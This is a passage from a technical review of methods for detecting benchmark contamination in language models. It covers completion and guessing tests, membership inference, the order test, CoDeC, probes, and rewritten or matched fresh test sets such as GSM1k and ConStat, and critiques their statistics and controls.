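The absence of false positives at 60% supports the finding of Wu and colleagues, who used exact match, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Anand puts the upper limit at 0.9%, treating the 420 model-problem pairs as independent, although all seven models had the same 60 problems. For a single model, no false positives in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

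Stock phrases shared between problems accounted for 21% of the flags, less than the 30% Anand had predicted before running the test. An example is "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. More of the flags arose because a problem's opening determined its ending, for instance when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier.

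He therefore compared each model with models from other families on the same problem, and kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L of the others was below 0.5. With 60% shown, this reduced the flagged share from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2. The comparison removes items with predictable endings, but it would also remove an item that most of the models had memorized.

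The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. The original model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly, but the new one completed only 2.6%. The new model may have lost the wording but kept the advantage contamination gave it in solving the problems. Anand did not measure that advantage, and he calls the result consistent with a false negative rather than proof of one.

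His recommendations are:

1. Report results by the number of words left, or test only endings of at least 15 words.
2. Show no more than 60% of an item.
3. Use exact match rather than a ROUGE-L threshold, and don't interpret an average ROUGE-L without a baseline from comparable unseen items.
4. Run the test on items in the same style from after the training cutoff, and report how many it flags.
5. Compare the model with other families on the same items.
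6. Treat a clean result as weak evidence.

The 15-word minimum would exclude many short items, including more than half of MATH-500, where the median ending is 11 words when 60% of each item is shown. It would also exclude the 11-word bamboo-sticks hypothesis. For NLI, the comparison with unseen items therefore matters more than the minimum length.

### Guessing a wrong option

For another test, in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice item, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. A model that knows the subject can work out a correct answer, but there are usually many possible wrong ones, so reproducing the hidden option suggests that the model has seen the item. The researchers first removed items with yes/no options, mathematical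 symbols or very similar options, because a model could infer the missing text from the other options.

On MMLU, ChatGPT supplied the exact wording 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%, compared with 0% for Llama 2 13B and 1% for Mistral 7B. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test items, its rate rose to nearly 100%. The test can therefore detect heavy exposure, but this experiment doesn't show how often the test flags items a model has never seen.

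Some of the successes could be good guesses. One question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT correctly supplied "Drug traffickers" as a missing wrong option, which is an obvious choice for such a list. Deng and colleagues note that GPT-4 did only slightly better than ChatGPT, which suggests that success does not depend much on general ability. Running the test on new questions by the same writers would be a stronger check.

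The 2026 audit *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* ran the test on 513 MMLU items and six newer models. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and at least half the words of 45.8%. The audit also hid one word of each question and counted an item as memorized if the model passed either task. By this rule, 72.5% of the items counted as memorized, which is implausibly high. The audit compares the hidden-word results with picking a word at random from the vocabulary, but a model can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the hidden word is "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?"

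DeepSeek-R1's results in the same audit look like a scoring problem. The model had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%) but no exact matches on either task. The audit attributes this to a distinctive kind of memory. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote long responses that contained the right words but always included other text. Its score of 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, far below the other five models, also suggests that the scoring mishandled its output.

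In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed far fewer hidden options on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance than on three older benchmarks. This is consistent with contamination of the older benchmarks. But the new questions came from a different procedure, and wrong options that follow a formula are easier to guess, so a high rate of correct guesses may partly reflect an annotation artifact.

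The threshold for calling a model contaminated is also arbitrary. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) sets it at an average ROUGE-L of 0.4. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.67 on ARC, 0.22 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on MMLU, so it counts as contaminated on MMLU by a margin of 0.01.

### Questioning the model about an item

An auditor can also ask a model what it remembers. The largest published attempt is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

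OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't mention. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with the approximate version of Django, a web framework, that introduced it. That shows knowledge of Django's later history, which could have come from the release notes rather than the benchmark.

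OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, original fix and hidden tests. It could try different prompts over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Staff then read the strong examples chosen for publication.

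The published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identifier. It reproduced the change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers, and closely matched the description.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they were already in the project's public code, which a model also receives during the test.
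- **GPT-5.2** received part of the description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines of the original fix. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines in a different place. The hint also makes the fix fairly easy to guess.

Gemini's answer is therefore the best evidence of the three. But Django's public history contains the fix, and the identifier includes the original pull request number, so the model may have learned from that history rather than from a copy of the benchmark. This distinction matters less for a programming benchmark, because the public fix is the solution to the item.

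OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions. It doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so the audit gives no contamination rate. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the same procedure found fewer and weaker cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This makes it less likely that the questioning alone produced the results, though Pro's longer fixes are also harder to recite.

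Anthropic looked for memorized fixes in models' ordinary attempts at these tasks, which avoids giving hints. A Claude model compared each attempt with the original fix and estimated the probability of memorization, discounting any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic also checked for copied comments. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the original's helper functions exactly. Using a deliberately sensitive setting, Anthropic removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. One suspicious attempt by any of the models compared was enough to remove a task, so these percentages are not rates for any single model.

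For questions with short factual answers, it may be enough to test the model without the tools it would normally need. Anthropic obtained its 15.1% bound for BrowseComp this way, using responses of up to 5,000 tokens. The figure counts every correct answer as memorized, including facts the model learned elsewhere, so it probably overstates memory of the benchmark. But it isn't a strict upper bound, because it leaves out longer responses, in which the model may also have recalled an answer, and anything the model would remember only after thinking.

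### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token given the text before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so they should be higher for a text in the training data than for a similar one that was not.

The simplest statistic is the average log-probability of all the tokens. But most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Min-K% therefore averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If E is the set of those tokens,

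Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E.

Words such as "bamboo" and "loading" are hard to guess in the bamboo-sticks premise, so a model that gives even these words a fairly high probability may have trained on the caption.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such methods as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes how Duan and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia, a set of open models with public training data. They found that the methods were barely better than chance at distinguishing training text from test text in the same collection. They attributed this to the size of the collection, most of which the models had seen only about once, and to near-duplicates, which make some unseen text almost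 identical to text the models had seen.

Better results in other studies often come from how researchers chose the two sets. WikiMIA, a common test of these methods, compares Wikipedia text about events before the models' training cutoff with text about later events. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as in whether the models were trained on them. Braun recounts that Das and colleagues trained a classifier that used only the text, without querying the language model, and it still achieved a high AUC. A recent date or name would be enough to tell the sets apart. A high AUC on such data is therefore no evidence that a method detects memory.

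An auditor who compares a benchmark with recent articles has the same problem. Braun requires that someone who sees only the texts be unable to tell which set they came from. The only exact way to meet this requirement is to split a single pool of items at random before training and train on only half, which outsiders can't do with a finished model. They can at least train a text-only classifier on their two sets. If it can tell the sets apart, the membership test can't be trusted.

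Using a threshold from a different dataset causes a similar problem. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tests whether models have seen ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA by comparing Min-K% values on these benchmarks with the value on WikiMIA. But exam questions and encyclopedia articles differ in predictability even if a model has seen neither.

Combining many items makes a weak signal easier to detect. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items, an AUC of 54% is about three standard errors above chance, although it barely helps determine whether the model has seen any single item. A small difference in style between the sets would be just as easy to detect, so the sets still need to be comparable, even when the sample is large.

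### The order test

The order test avoids this problem by comparing a benchmark with reordered copies of itself. Many benchmark files list their items in a fixed but arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not generally assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

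The auditor joins the items into one long text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then does the same for m random shuffles. If k shuffles are at least as probable as the published order,

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If the makers shuffled the file before publishing it and the model never saw it, the published order is just another random shuffle. Compared with m extra shuffles, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. With 99 extra shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, which would give p = 0.01. In general, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α. This holds for any model, however oddly it scores different orders, because it scores all the shuffles in the same way.

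Annotation artifacts can't produce a low p-value, because shuffling the order of the items leaves each item's text and label unchanged. A model that associates "not" with contradiction can use that association equally well in any order. This test therefore separates contamination from artifacts more cleanly than most others do.

The basic version is slow, since a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles of the whole file. Oren and colleagues therefore offer a faster version, which divides the file into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffles within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average zero, and a t-test can check whether they do. For example, if 50 blocks have an average difference of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, the standard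 error is 0.42, t is 2.8 and p is about 0.003. This version is only approximately valid, but it can produce very low p-values with far less computation.

"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" measures how much exposure its contamination test needs, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text plus ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items. The test missed the three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. The seven that appeared 10 to 100 times all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment, the test needed about four copies of a set to detect it reliably.

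They then tested five public models on up to eight benchmarks each and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC. If none of the models were contaminated, 38 tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time, so they treat the result as borderline.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Some files are sorted, numbered or contain near-duplicates next to each other, and any model may assign that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, where the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which trained only on medical research papers, in 14 of the 57 files. Auditors should include a control model like these, and benchmark makers can help by shuffling their files and saying so.

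*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination of four of them, including XQuAD, in the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, even a model that has never seen XQuAD may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. The test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which is evidence against order alone explaining the results, but a model that could not have seen the benchmarks would be a better control.

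A high p-value is weak evidence against most kinds of contamination, because the order test can't detect paraphrases, translations, items scattered across web pages, or a file that the developer shuffled before training. The test also requires token probabilities. Even a low p-value doesn't show which items the model remembers or whether contamination raised its score.

### Adding other items as context

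Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test called CoDeC, which also uses token probabilities. The auditor measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens on its own, then places another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again:

Δ(x) = log-probability of x after another item − log-probability of x alone.

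The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. An example from an unfamiliar benchmark usually helps, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. A model trained on the benchmark has already learned them, and the extra example may disrupt its recall. About 100 items are enough to compute the score, though a score of 80% then has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

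Across 13 open models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. But the seen sets included parts of general training collections, such as scientific papers, while the unseen sets were recent benchmarks, news and websites. The two groups therefore differ in more than whether the models had seen them, which is also a weakness of WikiMIA.

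A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the dataset the same. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on datasets from inside and outside their original training data, and the CoDeC scores always rose above 90%. However, a model fine-tuned on MMLU also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of item and can't show that a model has seen the test items. A model trained only on a benchmark's public training split could also get a high score.

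Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove exposure. They treat any score above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because some unseen datasets score as high as 60%. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested scored well below 80%.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's weights can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. If the model represents familiar text differently from new text, the probe might learn to recognise the difference without the auditor having to choose a statistic in advance.

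Liu and colleagues, whose work Braun reviews, reported an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA with such a probe, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative. But a probe can use differences in date and style as easily as any other classifier can. On the models that Oren and colleagues deliberately contaminated, where seen and unseen items came from the same datasets, the probe's AUC was only 54.0% for items included once and 51.9% for those included twice.

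Braun tried to remove the effect of surface differences between the texts by measuring how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer and subtracting the pattern expected from those differences alone. The method worked in simulations but found no contamination in real models, even the deliberately contaminated ones. One result had looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but that calculation treated the subtracted pattern as exactly known. When Braun included the uncertainty in that estimate, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

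This null result means that access to the weights currently gives an auditor no dependable advantage in detecting contamination. Models may still have an internal sign of familiarity, a question Braun leaves open.

### Training that hides the traces

All of these tests examine the finished model, so training after the exposure can affect their results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned models on half the questions of several benchmarks, with worked solutions, and tried ten detection methods. Some methods could initially tell the trained half from the rest. After a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers, detection became much weaker, but most of the score inflation remained. This happened even when the practice problems did not include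 the benchmark.

Most of the methods rely on a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions, and the reinforcement learning had made the models similarly confident about both. In a second experiment, the researchers started with models that could already reason well and added the benchmark questions and worked solutions at the very end of training. Scores rose sharply, but nearly all the methods performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen.

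The study did not include the order test, but that test would probably fail too, because it detects a memorized sequence of items and neither experiment trained a model on the benchmark as one continuous file. For current reasoning models, a clean result from any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that the training data was clean, especially if the developer had a reason to hide contamination.

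## Rewriting old items and writing matched new ones

Later training can hide the signs of memorization that completion and probability tests detect, yet leave the score inflated. An auditor can instead check whether the model scores as well on changed versions of the items, or on new items of the same kind. Both checks need only the model's answers.

The table lists five common rewrites. Each makes one kind of memory useless but leaves another usable, and can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

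| Rewrite | Memory that stops helping | Memory that still helps | Other reasons for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Recall that depends on exact wording | The question's content and answer | The rewording removes a cue or is harder to follow |
| Shuffled options | The answer's letter | The answer's text | The shuffle removes a position cue, or the model favours certain letters |
| New names | Recall that depends on the names | The answer and the solution | Unusual names |
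| New numbers | The answer | The method of solution | Harder arithmetic |
| "None of the others" as the correct option | The answer's text | The answer's letter, if its position stays the same | The format is harder, or the model rarely picks such options |

### Paraphrase and shuffled options

Paraphrase tests often give mixed results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used GPT-4o to reword about 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, which the paper attributes to reliance on familiar wording. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, but GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and GPT-4o's own wording may have been easier for it. On one of the benchmarks that Fang and colleagues reworded, four of nine models improved, three got worse and two stayed the same.

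The audit also used a stronger rewrite, in which GPT-4o described the key people or things in a question instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 54.5%. This version adds a step, since the model must first identify who or what the question is about. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because it is 7.0 points according to the audit's averages by model and 11.5 according to its averages by subject. All six models answered the same questions, which were spread almost evenly over the subjects, so the two figures should nearly agree.

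A more reliable paraphrase test would use several rewordings of each item, written by people or by a model that is not under audit. The auditor should also reword some items that the audited model can't have seen. If its score falls just as far on those, the drop on the old items is not evidence that it memorized them.

Shuffling the options tests whether a model has memorized the answer's letter. In the recycling question, for instance, a model may have memorized that the answer is C without learning anything about soda cans. Moving the soda can to A makes that memory misleading, so the model's score can drop by more than contamination had raised it. Suppose a model has memorized the letters for 200 of 1,000 four-option items and can solve 60% of all items without using memorized letters. It scores 68% in the published order, 8 points more than it would without contamination. If it keeps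 giving the old letters after a random shuffle, it gets only a quarter of those 200 right and scores 53%, a drop of 15 points.

Shuffling the options can also remove an artifact. If the item writers put the correct answer at C more often than chance, a model that favours C gains from the published order even if it has never seen the test items. To preserve this artifact, the auditor can shuffle the options but keep the number of correct answers at each letter the same. Repeating this with several shuffles shows how much the score varies when only the order changes. None of these tests will detect a model that has memorized the answer's text.

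### Changing names and numbers

Changing the numbers in a math problem changes the correct answer, as the edits in a contrast set do, but a computer can produce thousands of versions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems with 1,319 test items. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the prices change to $0.80 and $0.40, the correct answer becomes $28, but a model that has only memorized the original answer will still give $31.

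The researchers turned 100 test items into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They generated 50 versions of each template, which made 50 new test sets of 100 items, and tested 25 models. The table shows results for seven of the models. The last column divides the gap between the original score and the average new score by the standard deviation of the 50 new scores.

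| Model | Original items (%) | New versions, average (%) | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | −0.9 |

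If a model has never seen the original items, they are one more set of names and numbers for the same templates, so the original score should look like one of the other 50. By this standard, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B stand out, while the other gaps are small enough to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, although that score comes from only 100 items, and found nearly all the drops significant. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the two-sample test that Ivanova and colleagues proposed in reply.

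The original score was above the centre of the new scores for 21 of the 25 models. This is weaker evidence than 25 independent comparisons would give, because all the models answered the same 100 original items. If those items happen to be slightly easier than the generated versions, every model's score will shift in the same direction. The generated versions do have somewhat more three-digit answers, but Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

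They also changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, but fell further and varied more when the numbers changed. A model that has memorized the answers would produce this pattern, since new names leave the old answer correct, but so would a model that makes more mistakes with less convenient numbers. An auditor can tell these apart by counting how many wrong answers match the answers to the original items.

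*GSM-Symbolic* reports much larger drops, of up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. This is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of contamination, because the added detail makes the problem harder and a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake.

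### "None of the others"

Changing the numbers works only for items that contain numbers. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed a rewrite for multiple-choice items on any subject. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. They reason that a model can no longer match the question to an answer it has seen before, so it has to reject each of the other options.

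They tested the rewrite on two sets of questions. The first was MMLU, with 13,346 suitable questions in English and a professional Spanish translation. The second was UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that has never been public, with 950 suitable questions and an English translation. The table gives accuracy in each set's original language for six of the 16 models, and the average for all 16.

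| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, rewritten (%) | Private set, original (%) | Private set, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |
| Average of 16 models | 66 | 30 | 69 | 38 |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. In percentage points, the average drops are 36 and 31. They conclude that the models depend heavily on memorized content.

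The private set makes that conclusion hard to accept. The models can't have memorized its questions from the web, yet they lost almost as many points on it as on MMLU. Something other than memory of test items must explain most of the drop, and contamination of MMLU can explain at most 4 or 5 points. Even those points could have another cause, since the two sets cover different subjects and some private questions have only three options.

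One likely cause is that the new format is harder. A model can often answer an ordinary question with partial knowledge, because it only has to find the best option, but to choose "None of the others" it must be confident that every other option is wrong. The rewrite also makes the answer to some questions debatable. For example, if a question asks which of four countries has the largest population and the rewrite replaces the correct one, the largest of the remaining three is arguably a correct answer.

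Models may also have learned to avoid "none of the others", which Sánchez Salido and colleagues note is often included in exams but seldom correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on MMLU, where blind guessing would give about 25%. A model that was guessing because its memorized answer had been removed would score higher than 9%. The habit of avoiding this option would come from how people write exam questions, so it is closer to an annotation artifact than to contamination.

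Memorization also does not always lead to a drop in accuracy. A model that has memorized "soda can" as the answer to the recycling question may correctly choose "None of the others" because "soda can" is no longer an option. If "None of the others" takes the old answer's position, a model that has memorized only the letter will also be right.

The best control is to make the same replacement in new items that match the old ones. If the format causes the drop, the score will fall equally far on both sets, and only the extra drop on the old items can be due to memory. A second control tests whether the model avoids the option "None of the others". The auditor substitutes it for a wrong option and leaves the correct answer in place. If the model almost never picks the new option, even when it gets the item wrong, it is probably avoiding that option.

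Sánchez Salido and colleagues used the translations as another check, because models are less likely to have seen the translated questions. On average, the models dropped further on the translations than on the originals. The drop on MMLU was 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in the original English, and on the private set it was 50.2% in English and 49.8% in the original Spanish. This contradicts the paper's statement that the models dropped further on the original versions, as contamination would predict.

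### Why matched fresh items work better

Rewriting an item changes several things at once, so a drop in score has several possible causes. A matched set of new items is designed to remove only the model's prior exposure to the test. Its writers follow the original instructions, so the new items should contain the same artifacts as the old ones, such as the "not" in the caption about the boy and the ducks. If the two sets are equally difficult, the difference in scores is the effect of exposure.

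Improving the items at the same time, for example by hiring experts or balancing negation across the labels, makes the benchmark better but weakens it as a test for contamination. The new set then lacks both the leaked items and the old cues, so a drop in score could come from losing either.

A fresh set can miss the effect of training on many items in the benchmark's style, because that training may raise a model's score on old and new items alike.

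### GSM1k, a matched set for GSM8K

The best-known matched set is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built to imitate GSM8K and described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data. People wrote all the problems without help from language models.

To match the new problems to GSM8K, the researchers showed each writer three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of calculations and asked for a new one that needed the same number. They requested each number of calculations as often as it occurs in GSM8K. A second person got the same answer as the writer on 1,419 of the 2,108 new problems, and 1,375 of those passed a quality audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded some until the answer sizes matched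 too, which left 1,205 problems.

They then tested the match in three ways:

- **Appearance:** People saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.
- **Human speed:** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, but the test is too small to rule out a modest difference.
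- **Older models:** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets. This is the most relevant check, but models of that generation solve so few of these problems that there is little room for a gap.

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. With sets of this size and scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference is nearly 2 points, so a 3-point gap in a single model could easily be chance. A consistent gap across a model family is more convincing. The Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K in almost every version and size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

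Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports partial memorization as a cause but doesn't prove it, because a model trained on many similar problems would also assign the text a higher probability.

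A model that has seen the test items can still show only a small gap, because a model that could solve 95% of the problems without having seen them has at most 5 points to gain from memory. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap. The company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

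These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The GSM-Symbolic measurements from later that year are mostly consistent with them. Phi-2 and the small Mistral models again had some of the largest gaps, and GPT-4o had almost none. By then the strongest models scored around 95% on GSM8K, so the benchmark could no longer reveal much contamination in them.

### ConStat: comparing a model with other models

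Few auditors can spend as much effort on matching as Scale AI did. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, therefore correct for differences in difficulty afterwards, using reference models. Their method asks what score on the benchmark one would expect from a model with a given score on a comparison set:

δ = score on the benchmark − H(score on the comparison set).

The function H converts a score on the comparison set into the expected score on the benchmark. To estimate it, the auditor tests the reference models on both sets, ranks the scores on each set separately, and pairs scores of the same rank. A smooth curve through these pairs gives H. In an example from the paper, a model scores 60% on the comparison set. The curve gives an expected benchmark score of 37%, but the model actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the auditor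 recalculates it many times with random samples of the items and reference models.

What δ measures depends on the comparison set. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds for GSM8K and two other benchmarks, and the first two for MMLU:

| Comparison set | How they obtained it | What a large δ can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same items, reworded | GPT-4 Turbo rewrote them | The model remembers the exact wording |
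| New items of the same kind | GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 per benchmark | The model remembers the items or their content |
| A different benchmark for the same task | For GSM8K, they chose MathQA | The model remembers the items, uses cues specific to the benchmark, or is better at its format |

They call all three results contamination because they define contamination as a high score that does not carry over to similar tests. Under the narrower definition, comparing results with a different benchmark does not test for contamination, since artifacts can produce the same gap.

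Compared with MathQA, the GSM8K scores of Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini were too high by 39 and 19 points, respectively. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while these models had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions with a single token. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap, because small models trained for reasoning lose most when they can't write out their reasoning.

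To validate the method, the researchers deliberately trained 61 models on half of a benchmark, using either the original items or reworded ones. The new items revealed inflation in 98% of the models, and the reworded items revealed it in 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. Estimates from the new items also agreed closely with the true effect (r² = 0.94), which the researchers measured by comparing each model's scores on the half it had trained on with its scores on the other half. All 61 models were contaminated, so this experiment doesn't show how often the method flags a clean model.

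In the same experiment, the estimated inflation on GSM8K was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with reworded ones. A paraphrase test alone would have missed more than half of the effect, because the models had learned something that still helped when the items were reworded.

Among the 20 models they used for reference, they found no sign that any had memorized the items' exact wording. With new items, they found five cases of inflated scores, including 8 points each for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and Llama 3 70B on ARC. The Mistral result agrees with GSM1k. The other three cases, of 3 to 4 points, were all on HellaSwag and are harder to interpret, because items written entirely by GPT-4 Turbo may lack the difference in style between HellaSwag's human-written and machine-written endings. A model that relied on that difference more than the reference models did would then look contaminated.

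The method also depends on the choice of reference models. If they are all contaminated, it detects only inflation beyond what they share. A model also probably finds items it wrote itself easier, so the results for GPT-4 Turbo would be unreliable.

### Anthropic's decisions on CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

In April 2026, Anthropic used rewritten items to decide whether it could report a CharXiv score for Claude Mythos Preview, after finding most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in the model's training data. Staff rewrote 100 items by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart became one about the second-lowest.

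Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memory probably contributed little to its model's result, and reported the full score of 86.1% without tools.

The conclusion is reasonable for a large effect, because the model's score should have dropped sharply when the answers changed if it had been reciting them. The test is weaker for a small effect. All three models improved, which suggests that the rewritten items were somewhat easier, and that could hide a loss of a few points. With 100 items and scores near 86%, each score also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A model known not to have seen CharXiv would have shown how much easier the new versions were, but the two competitors can't serve that purpose because Anthropic could search only its own training data.

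MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, had a similar problem. Many of its images were in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework-help sites. But few of its questions have an obvious equivalent of the same difficulty. Charts and figures would have been easier to adapt, but there were few of them, and Anthropic judged that testing only those would give a biased result. Anthropic therefore left the MMMU-Pro score out of the system card.

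Both benchmarks use images, but the same procedure works for text. A question about the largest figure in a financial report can become one about the second largest. A question about why a treaty failed has no such equivalent. An auditor who can't write equivalents for most of a benchmark should say that the effect of contamination is unknown.

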